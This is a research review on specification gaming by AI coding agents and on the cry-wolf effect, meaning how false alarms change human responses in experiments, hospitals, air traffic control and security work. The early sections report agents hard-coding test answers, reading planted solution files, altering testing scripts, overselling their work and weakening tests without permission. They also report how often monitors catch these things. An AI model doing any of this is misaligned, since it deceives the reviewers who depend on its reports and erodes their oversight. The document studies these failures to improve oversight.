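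Gaming rates also vary between models, and capability alone doesn't explain the differences. AISI found no clear trend with capability, and Rogero lists some benchmarks where more capable models game more and others where they game less. Training seems to matter more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which largely rewards a model for answers that pass automatic checks. The gaming rate rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. Thaman found a much larger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base, with gaming rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, though their later training differed in several ways.

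### What a working reviewer would meet

The figures that best represent ordinary coding work come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 sessions in which people used agents on real projects. It used a model to judge how often agents oversold their work, making it sound more complete or better tested than it was, and how often they weakened tests or reviews without permission. Among the sessions from a public dataset, 1.8% involved severe overselling and 1.9% involved severe weakening of tests or reviews.

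These rates are conservative in one respect, because a case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. The researchers also had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent before they counted it. Overselling is broader than specification gaming, since an agent can exaggerate without exploiting any test or score, but a reviewer faces the same kind of false claim either way. Someone overseeing everyday coding might therefore meet a severe case in roughly one session in 30 to 50, plus an unknown number of milder ones.

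The theory also depends on the share of claimed successes that are genuine, which both gaming and honest mistakes reduce. Gabor and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for problems with sound tests. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed all the visible tests on 70 problems, and 61 of those solutions were honest and correct. For Codex, running GPT-5, it was 112 of 114. These base rates, 87% and 98%, are far above the 10% at which even an ideal reviewer might dismiss about half of all genuine findings, so a reviewer has little reason to become very strict. Reviewers have more reason to be suspicious of surprising results on very hard tasks, where gaming can produce many of the claimed successes.

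### Instructions, reasoning and harder-to-game tasks

In a METR test, o3 usually planned to game a task even when told not to. METR added different instructions to a task that o3 often gamed, ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to game. It did in 80% of runs with no added instruction, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". According to Rogero's reproduction of the table, the rate was 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, so chance could explain it. The test gives no evidence that asking for intended methods reduced gaming, but it does not show that it increased gaming.

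Specific prohibitions work better than general warnings, at least for some models. Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, 15.9% with a general warning about unintended solutions, and none when told not to open files containing solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and still 16.3% when told not to read the folder that held them. Organisations mostly have to rely on general warnings because they do not know every shortcut in advance.

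Prasad and colleagues' prompt against shortcuts lowered the average gaming rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that came from GPT-5.4. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not lower the rate. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it. In matched cases where an agent gamed both with and without the prompt against shortcuts, the prompt raised the share in which the agent openly questioned the method's validity from 9.7% to 26.5%. Those cases would be easier to judge for a reviewer who reads the agent's notes.

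Giving a model an acceptable way to fail can also reduce gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they could not solve, the rate of inventing an answer for the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%. This worked less well on programming problems.

More reasoning does not appear to reduce gaming. In the same study, all six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at high effort than at low effort, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models also gamed at high rates with no reasoning, so gaming does not rise steadily with reasoning effort.

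Changing the task is more effective than changing the instructions. Thaman protected the files used for grading, restricted access to other files and added checks between steps. Gaming fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%), so honest work did not become noticeably harder.

Hardening a task may stop gaming from succeeding without stopping models from trying. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed later versions of the code and blocked internet access before giving agents 20 difficult tasks from large software projects. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution in at least some runs. Gui chose tasks hard enough to trigger gaming, so the result is weak evidence of how often gaming happens elsewhere. A reviewer who sees only final outputs would see fewer false successes on hardened tasks, but one who reads full transcripts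 would still see many attempts and might become just as suspicious.

### How accurate the detectors are

METR searched for gamed runs by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having a monitor model read transcripts. These methods missed some gamed runs and flagged many runs that were not gamed. When METR applied both to the same runs by an older Claude model, they found five gamed runs in total, but only two were found by both methods. METR described the monitor as crude and thought a much better one was feasible.

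Detectors do well when the evidence is clear. Thaman's benchmark logs every command and file access and flags runs by fixed rules. Manual checks found three false positives among 50 flagged runs, all borderline, and no missed gaming among 50 unflagged runs. On the EvilGenie problems with sound tests, GPT-5 acting as a judge flagged one honest solution among nearly 290 submissions and missed none of the known cases of gaming. There were only 12 such cases, however, and people did not review every solution that the judges had cleared. On the few problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two cases of gaming, though Gabor and colleagues thought most of its disputed verdicts there were defensible.

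Two model judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are. Prasad and colleagues' two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then compared the judges with human verdicts on 25 cases, most of them difficult, and each judge matched the human on 19. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 cases, but the human disagreed with them on 5 of those 23.

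*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a harder test called TRACE. It contains 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest, which an AI model wrote and people checked. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 averages a detector's performance on gamed and honest transcripts, so these scores are not the share of gaming that GPT-5.2 caught. Guessing by coin toss would score about 50% on this mix.

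A detector can score poorly because its criterion for flagging is strict, as well as because its sensitivity is low. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged transcripts one at a time, every transcript it flagged was gamed, but it missed a great many other gamed ones. Detectors often cleared gamed work because the user in the transcript had accepted it. They were better at identifying the type of gaming when 90% of the transcripts in a group were honest than when only 25% were. If people have the same difficulty, frequent gaming could reduce their sensitivity as well as change their criterion.

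The detectors in TRACE unanimously flagged 3.5% of the honest transcripts, so a single detector presumably flagged at least that many. Deshpande and colleagues deliberately made these transcripts hard to recognise as honest, so ordinary work might draw fewer false flags. When gaming is rare, the rate of false flags determines whether most flags are correct. If agents game 20 of 1,000 outputs, a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of honest ones, as GPT-5 did on EvilGenie's clear problems, raises about 3 false flags, but one that wrongly flags 3.5% raises about 34.

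Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. This may be partly because the models misunderstood the rules.

### Why held-out tests make mistakes

An agent cannot see held-out tests while it works, so a general solution should pass them and a program that merely stores the answers to the visible tests should fail. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem and had people review the suspicious results. On problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Four of the nine were honest attempts, and each of these failed only one held-out test. An honest program can fail because it overlooks an unusual case or runs too slowly.

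Held-out tests can also pass code that does not solve the problem. Three times, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that worked for many inputs but not in general, and it passed every visible and held-out test because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Gabor and colleagues consider such shortcuts a grey area between gaming and a best effort, but a reviewer who accepted one as a full solution would still be mistaken. In another case, Gemini's program was correct and passed the held-out tests, which could not reveal that Gemini had also altered the testing script.

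Some gamed solutions fail even the visible tests because the agent hard-codes only a few of the answers. A team that looks for gaming only among successful runs will miss these and underestimate the gaming rate, though this matters little for deciding which code to accept.

The size of a performance drop on held-out data can be more informative than whether a drop occurred. In Prasad and colleagues' prediction tasks with planted shortcuts, 72% of the runs judged honest did at least slightly worse on the held-out data. Their median increase in error was 0.012, compared with 1.005 for the runs judged gamed. The judges had seen the held-out scores before deciding, so this difference does not independently confirm their verdicts. Still, a reviewer who treated every drop as gaming would have rejected most of the runs judged honest.

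## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed true alarms

Even an ideal reviewer misses more genuine findings when most claims are false. Experiments with alarms can show whether people do too, and whether they dismiss more than an ideal reviewer would. In most of these experiments, the experimenter set the share of alarms that were true, so differences in how people responded probably came from the alarms rather than from differences in setting or participants.

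### Cancelled shocks and cockpit alarms

In experiments published in the early 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. He announced a shock, cancelled it and then announced another, to see whether people feared the new threat less and were less likely to protect themselves. In one design, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and people had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Fearing a shock is very different from reviewing code, though, and later researchers mostly measured how often people respond to alarms.

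Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required thought and manual skill. While they worked, alarms like those in a civilian cockpit went off. The alarms varied in urgency, and 25%, 50% or 75% of them were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, an earlier dissertation on the same experiment, reports that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

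Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 400 alarms go off and 100 of them are true. A person who matches answers 100 alarms, in effect at random, so they respond to about 25 true alarms and 75 false ones, and miss the other 75 true alarms. The table compares this with answering every alarm and ignoring every alarm. The last column shows the total harm, counting a needless response as 1 and a miss as 10.

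| True alarms, out of 400 | Policy | True alarms missed | False alerts answered | Total errors | Cost if a miss is ten times worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Match | 75 | 75 | 150 | 825 |
| 100 | Ignore all | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | Answer all | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 300 | Match | 75 | 75 | 150 | 825 |
| 300 | Ignore all | 300 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 300 | Answer all | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

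Suppose 400 alarms sound and a quarter of them are true. If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, ignoring every alarm produces 100 errors, while matching, which means responding to a random quarter of the alarms, produces 150 on average. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best policy is to answer every alarm, and matching does almost three times as much harm. Matching is never better than the better of these two policies, and here it equals them only if a miss is exactly three times as bad as a needless response.

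People can miss true alarms needlessly even when most alarms are true. If three quarters of alarms are true and a person answers only three quarters of them to match, they still miss a quarter of the true ones. Answering every alarm would miss none and be correct more often overall.

### When people can check an alarm

A reviewer of AI output can usually investigate before deciding. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants, that tested how much this matters. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic inspection system raised an alarm about any container it classified as faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Participants learned this from a practice round, and the researchers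 then told them the exact figures. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one.

The 56 students in the first experiment could not check the alarms. When only 10% of alarms were true, they answered about 16% of them in the second half of the session. When 70% or 90% were true, they answered almost all of them. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.54), with reliability accounting for about half of the variation in response rates once other factors were set aside.

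The averages looked much like probability matching, but they hid large differences between individuals, including a group who answered few or no alarms. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, usually answering a larger share than matching would predict. The remaining three answered nearly every alarm.

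In the second experiment, 80 students could check a container against data that were always correct. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. Being able to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were 70% true, where people more often acted without checking. Because checking took time, participants in the groups where at most half of the alarms were true completed only about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

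Making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Giving participants an extra task reduced it more. With the extra task, participants ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the twelve people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. When 30% of alarms were true, participants still checked most of them.

This is perhaps the most useful of the alarm experiments for AI oversight. It suggests that people will tolerate a very high share of false claims if checking is quick and they have time for it, but that a heavy workload can bring back the cry-wolf effect.

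### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. An overseer complies with a monitor for specification gaming by investigating the outputs it flags, and relies on it by not reading the others. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, while undetected problems should reduce reliance.

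A more sensitive alert setting produces more false alerts and fewer undetected problems, so designers usually have to trade one error against the other. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied this trade-off with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a rough stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An automatic alert helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the time. For 12 pilots, its errors were split evenly between false alerts and undetected conflicts, and for another 12, there were four false alerts for every undetected conflict.

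The pilots who got more false alerts kept the cursor closer to its target, with an average error of 245 against 274, about 11% less. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to reliance, meaning that those pilots could trust the system when it was silent and so spent less time watching the traffic.

The loss of compliance was small and inconsistent. Overall, response times did not differ reliably between the two groups. The pilots with more false alerts were about a second slower when the cursor was easy to control, and also when the alert had a middle "maybe" level. A separate analysis found that they complied more than the other group when the alert was a plain on-off one. They were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d-prime of 3.38 against 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that waiting longer gave each conflict time to become clearer, but they could not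 fully explain such a large difference.

A likely reason for the weak cry-wolf effect is that the alerts in the two groups were almost equally believable. The counts for the on-off alert imply that 78% of alerts were true in one group and 72% in the other. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect could be much larger in systems where most alerts are false. They also compared two separate experiments with only 12 pilots each, so differences between the pilots may explain some of the differences in results.

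Other studies disagree about whether false alerts reduce reliance. According to Wickens and Colcombe, a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley did not find the improvement on the other task. Manzey and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that false alerts can reduce reliance as well as compliance, but found no clear sign of this in their own four experiments. If Dixon and colleagues are right, a monitor that often flags honest work could also lead overseers to distrust it when it flags nothing, and they would then have to spend time on outputs it had cleared.

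### Advice on salting roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alerts lead people to ignore advice they should follow. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, details the experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, but if they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

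A computerised aid recommended whether to salt, and LeClerc varied how likely freezing had to be before it recommended salting. At a 10% threshold, the aid recommended salting on 56 of the 60 nights, and 68% of those recommendations were false alerts. At a 40% threshold, it recommended salting on only 15 nights, and 53% of those recommendations were false alerts, but it failed to recommend salting on 11 of the 18 nights that froze. Half of the groups with an aid also saw the probability of freezing, while a control group saw only the temperature forecast. The analysis covered 354 of the 388 participants.

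In the table, a compliance score of 1.10 means people's decisions agreed with the advice 10% more often than the control group's would have. The expected loss is the average nightly cost of a person's choices, given the true chance of freezing.

| Threshold for advising salt | False alerts | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: with probability | Expected loss: advice only | Expected loss: with probability |
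| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

There was a moderate cry-wolf effect. People complied less and made worse decisions at the 10% threshold than at the 20% threshold. Averaged over both kinds of forecast, the difference in expected loss was $37 a night, or about half a standard deviation. Compliance was also lower at the 40% threshold than at the 20% threshold, perhaps because the aid missed so many freezing nights. On average, people's trust ratings for the forecasts kept rising as false alerts became rarer, even where compliance fell. So asking reviewers how far they trust a system may not reveal how often they will act on its reports.

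Showing the probability helped more than reducing false alerts. Among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decisions. At the 20% threshold, showing the probability reduced the expected loss by $59 a night, or about 0.9 standard deviations. The lowest possible loss was $920, and the reduction was nearly half of the loss above that minimum.

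The advice at the 20% threshold was already the best available, so anyone who always followed it would have gained nothing from seeing the probability. The probability probably helped because people did not always follow the advice, and it meant they could disregard the aid on the nights when the risk was lowest.

In every group, more than half of the recommendations to salt were false, and the experiment compared bad records with slightly worse ones. It might have found a larger effect if some groups had received mostly true alerts.

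Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, made a wider comparison, with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points, which they lost if the weather was extreme and they had no protection. After seeing a forecast, they stated the most they would pay for protection. In the first nine seasons, about three quarters of the warnings proved true for one group and only about 42% for another. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast.

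When that forecast was a warning, people who had seen many false alerts offered 305 points on average, and the comparison group offered 330. The effect was statistically clear but small (0.2 standard deviations). When the forecast gave no warning, both groups offered 170 points, so false alerts had not affected how much people relied on the absence of a warning.

The 25-point reduction was much smaller than the difference in the warnings' track records might justify. Someone who cared only about average winnings and judged warnings only by how often they had come true would have offered about 160 points less for protection in the group with more false alerts. A smaller reduction was reasonable, however, because nine seasons are a short history and each forecast stated its own probability.

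### Rare targets

Even when no alarm is involved, people searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with visual searches, and researchers have since found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. The effect is relevant to a reviewer looking for a few genuine findings among many worthless ones, even if the reviewer has never felt deceived.

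People might miss rare targets because they stop searching too early, press the "nothing here" button out of habit, fail to notice the target, or demand more evidence before reporting it. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) used a task that ruled out the first two explanations, because participants could not end the search early and had no button for reporting that nothing was there. In one experiment, 44 undergraduates watched 35 discs that slowly changed colour, and pressed a key whenever one turned green for two seconds. They still missed a larger share of the targets, and responded to the others more slowly, when 10 targets appeared in 15 minutes than when 60 did.

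The prevalence effect can be large. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed data that Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021. Students had judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. One experiment had 39 students, and blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the images in each block. Another had 57 students, and blasts made up 10%, 50% or 90%. The experimenters told the students the percentage before each block. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them on average.

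Taking a majority vote of seven students reduced errors in most conditions but increased the misses at 10%. Voting helps only if the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person independently has a probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 48.9%, a majority of three would be right 48.4% of the time, so adding two more opinions would make the result slightly worse. A company that sends each surprising AI finding to several reviewers could have the same problem if the reviewers all share a strict criterion. Epping and colleagues then tested remedies in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a medical labelling platform.

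Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, examined whether rarity changes the criterion or sensitivity. They showed each cell for two seconds and did not tell people how common blasts were. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% during the experiment. People learned whether they were right after every answer in one part of the experiment but not in the other.

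With feedback, novices became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts became rare, but their ability to tell blasts from other cells (d-prime) did not reliably change. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect. Medical professionals showed the same pattern, but the shift with feedback was smaller.

The stricter criterion also persisted. Twelve of the novices did the part with feedback first and then the other part, in which half of the cells were again blasts. They were still strict after 120 images. Reviewers who move from an unreliable AI model to a better one might be just as slow to relax their criterion.

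Without feedback, people can also become less strict as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. Lyu and colleagues describe work by Levari and others in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people who got no feedback began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. They similarly judged more research proposals unethical as unethical ones became rarer. The effect is less consistent when the right answer is more clearly defined, as it is with blood cells. A reviewer who never learns which findings were genuine might gradually apply a looser standard for what counts as genuine.

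### Do people become too strict?

The students' 51% miss rate may not be a serious failure if misses and false alarms matter equally. Under that assumption, when 10% of cases are genuine, an ideal reviewer with a d-prime of 2 misses 54%, and a reviewer with lower sensitivity should miss more. The students were therefore too strict only if their d-prime was above about 2.1. That seems doubtful, since Lyu and colleagues' novices got only 68% right, although they saw a different mix of images. In a real clinic, however, the same miss rate would be indefensible, because overlooking leukaemia is far worse than sending a healthy sample for another look.

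In the alarm experiments, people also adjusted less than they should have when both kinds of error were penalized equally and they could not check the alarms. When 90% of alarms were false, Manzey and colleagues' participants answered 16% of them, although ignoring them all would have earned more points. Probability matching is a similar compromise between answering every alarm and answering none.

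Ignoring advice that is often wrong can be a mistake when misses cost more. Even at the 10% threshold, 32% of the recommendations to salt in LeClerc's experiment proved correct. Salting was worthwhile at a 20% chance of freezing, so someone who saw only the advice and knew its record should have followed it every time. In an earlier version of the task, nearly 60% of the recommendations were false alerts, but following them was still the best policy. Participants followed the advice for three nights on average before abandoning it. LeClerc also found that people made the mistake of not salting more often than the mistake of salting needlessly.

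These results are consistent with each other if people respond too weakly to both the base rate and the stakes. When genuine cases are rare and both kinds of error matter equally, responding too weakly to the base rate makes people too lenient. When a miss is very serious, responding too weakly to the stakes makes them too strict. This explanation is also consistent with Bliss's finding that response rates changed only modestly for more important alarms, and with Bohil and Maddox's evidence that people adjust better to base rates than to payoffs. If it applies to AI oversight, reviewers are most likely to be too dismissive of rare, critical findings, while their judgement of routine claims may be about right or too generous.

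### How far this carries over to AI output

The experiments show that false alerts can cause people to respond less, and in the blood-cell task the criterion changed but sensitivity did not. But most of the experiments used students, who judged cases quickly in short sessions with little at stake. The alarms also provided almost no evidence beyond their track record, so people had to depend on that. An AI agent that reports a security hole usually explains it and may include a working demonstration, so a reviewer who can assess this evidence should depend less on the agent's track record.

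A more important difference is that gamed outputs imitate success and can become more convincing, because training may favour those that pass reviewers' checks. False alarms result from noisy data or a cautious setting and do not improve in this way. The alarm experiments held the quality of the evidence fixed, so they cannot show what happens when it worsens, and they may understate how many genuine findings reviewers would miss.

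The results probably apply best to gaming flags and to warnings from AI systems. Like fire alarms, both require someone to act, and the easy response is to ignore them. The results apply less well to claims of success, such as an agent's report that it fixed a bug, because the easy response is to accept them.

Checking an AI agent's claim is also much harder than checking an alarm in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, where a check took eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Checking whether an agent has really found a security hole or made a program faster could take hours, and a cleverly gamed result might still pass. A reviewer with many such claims to check is more like the participants who had an extra task, some of whom ignored nearly every alarm.

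## Field records of how people respond to frequent false alarms

In the laboratory, people ignored more alarms when most were false, especially if checking took time and they had other work to do. Nurses, air traffic controllers, security analysts and people who live where tornadoes are common face the same problem with far more at stake. Some evidence suggests that nurses and people under tornado warnings respond less or later after many false alarms, but air traffic controllers do not seem to.

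### Hospital monitors

Intensive-care monitors raise an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing or blood oxygen looks abnormal. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of these alarms, but at least about 80% of the rest were also false.

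Emergencies were much rarer than true alarms. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Of these, 334 were for true episodes in one patient, whose implanted device quickly ended them. Of the other 3,527 alarms, 12 (about one in 290) were for true episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

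The monitor's screen did not always show enough to tell a true alarm from a false one. In one false alarm, six of the seven heart signals looked like a dangerous rhythm, probably because the patient was doing something like brushing their teeth. The seventh was normal, but the bedside screen did not routinely show it.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) measured how nurses at a children's hospital responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done. Researchers filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Reviewers of the footage classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward were actionable.

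The researchers then timed how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was there. They compared this response time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
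| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 0 to 29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30 to 79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0 to 29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward | 30 to 79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

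The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. On the ward, however, the median response time was lowest in the group with the most alarms. The increase came from the slowest responses, with a quarter of the alarms in that group going unanswered for nearly an hour or longer.

These delays are consistent with alarm fatigue, but they may not have been mistakes. Bonafide and colleagues classed an alarm as potentially critical based on its type, such as a low oxygen reading, not on whether the child was confirmed to be in danger. A nurse who has just had 80 needless alarms from one child has good reason to expect the next to be needless too. There were too few real emergencies to show whether nurses were also slow to respond to those.

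Slow responses may also have caused some of the high alarm counts. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the monitor may keep sounding needless alarms until a nurse fixes it.

Workload is another possible cause, and the sample was too small to adjust for it or for how ill each child was. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes later research by Bonafide and colleagues in which response times varied with how long nurses had been working, how many patients they had, how tired they were and how ill the child was. An earlier study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues also found slower responses for the quarter of adult orthopaedic patients with the most alarms. This suggests that the association is real but does not show what causes it. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers still lack good evidence on how strongly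 the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, and have not agreed on how to measure it.

Even if alarms did slow the nurses down, distrust may not have been the reason. In the children's intensive-care unit, about 76% of the alarms correctly described the child's condition, so most of the non-actionable ones were true but unimportant. In AI oversight terms, the nurses were more like a reviewer who receives a long list of correct but trivial findings than one whom an agent has repeatedly deceived.

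### Deaths after ignored alarms

Drew and colleagues describe a case that the press reported in 2010, in which a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and US health officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

The number of such deaths is very uncertain. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cites 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010 in a Food and Drug Administration database. Kowalczyk (2011) reports in a *Boston Globe* investigation that the research organisation ECRI found 216 in the same database over about the same period. ECRI counted deaths that involved problems with monitor alarms, which may explain part of the difference.

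Neither figure counts just the true alarms that staff heard and ignored. Kowalczyk's cases include some where staff programmed monitors wrongly or forgot to turn them on. ABC News' *Ventilator Alarms Linked to Patient Deaths* (2011) reports a similar analysis of 119 deaths involving ventilator alarms. The ventilator had malfunctioned in two cases, and the other 117 include alarms that staff ignored, did not hear or had set incorrectly. Only the ignored alarms could reflect a cry-wolf effect, and a nurse might have ignored one because another patient needed help.

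The method of searching also affects the count. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes a search in Pennsylvania for words such as "alarm", "monitor" or "telemetry" in reports of deaths in certain hospital units. The search found 187 reports. A report can contain one of these words even if no one ignored an alarm, and the search will miss a death if the report does not mention the alarm.

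### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will soon be too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) covers 497 of these alerts at five facilities. The researchers used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took and whether the aircraft came too close.

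Wickens and colleagues found that, overall, 47% of the alerts to air traffic controllers were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. They concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent, and found instead that controllers often acted before the alert.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an earlier study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows how common this was. It compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers told pilots. Controllers made no response to 62% of the alerts on long-distance routes and 44% of those near airports. Many of these alerts involved military, training or helicopter flights whose movements the controllers had already arranged.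 When controllers did respond to an aircraft in a conflict alert, 67% of their responses came before the alert.

Even when a controller's first response was an instruction given after the alert, the median delay was about 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. Their response times alone might make them look as fatigued as the nurses, but they could watch the aircraft while they waited.

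Controllers therefore depended little on the alerts. In the laboratory studies' terms, their compliance with alerts mattered less because they did not rely on the absence of an alert to mean there was no conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that as many as 87% of conflict alerts on long-distance routes, and 81% near airports, gave controllers no useful new information. These figures are much higher than Wickens and colleagues' 47%, partly because they include correct alerts about conflicts that controllers had already dealt with.

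The evidence against a cry-wolf effect has limits. With only five facilities to compare, a modest effect would be hard to detect. The alerts were also fairly credible, since slightly more than half were true, whereas in the laboratory responses fell most when only about one alarm in ten was true.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much less reliable system in West Africa. Over 11 months, it raised 315 short-term conflict alerts, and 313 were false. In 229 of them, the computer had mistaken one aircraft for two because its position sensors disagreed. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they usually examined the false alerts before acknowledging them, and seven said they suppressed them because there were so many.

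No accident or other reportable incident followed any of the alerts, but two true alerts in 11 months are too few to estimate how often controllers would miss one. The controllers also had other, more accurate warnings of possible conflicts, so the seven who suppressed the alerts may have been sensibly relying on those instead. That would be safe as long as the other warnings did not fail at the same time.

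### Security operations centres

Security analysts investigate alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and conducted 21 interviews about these alarms. The practitioners described high rates of false positives that they had to check by hand.

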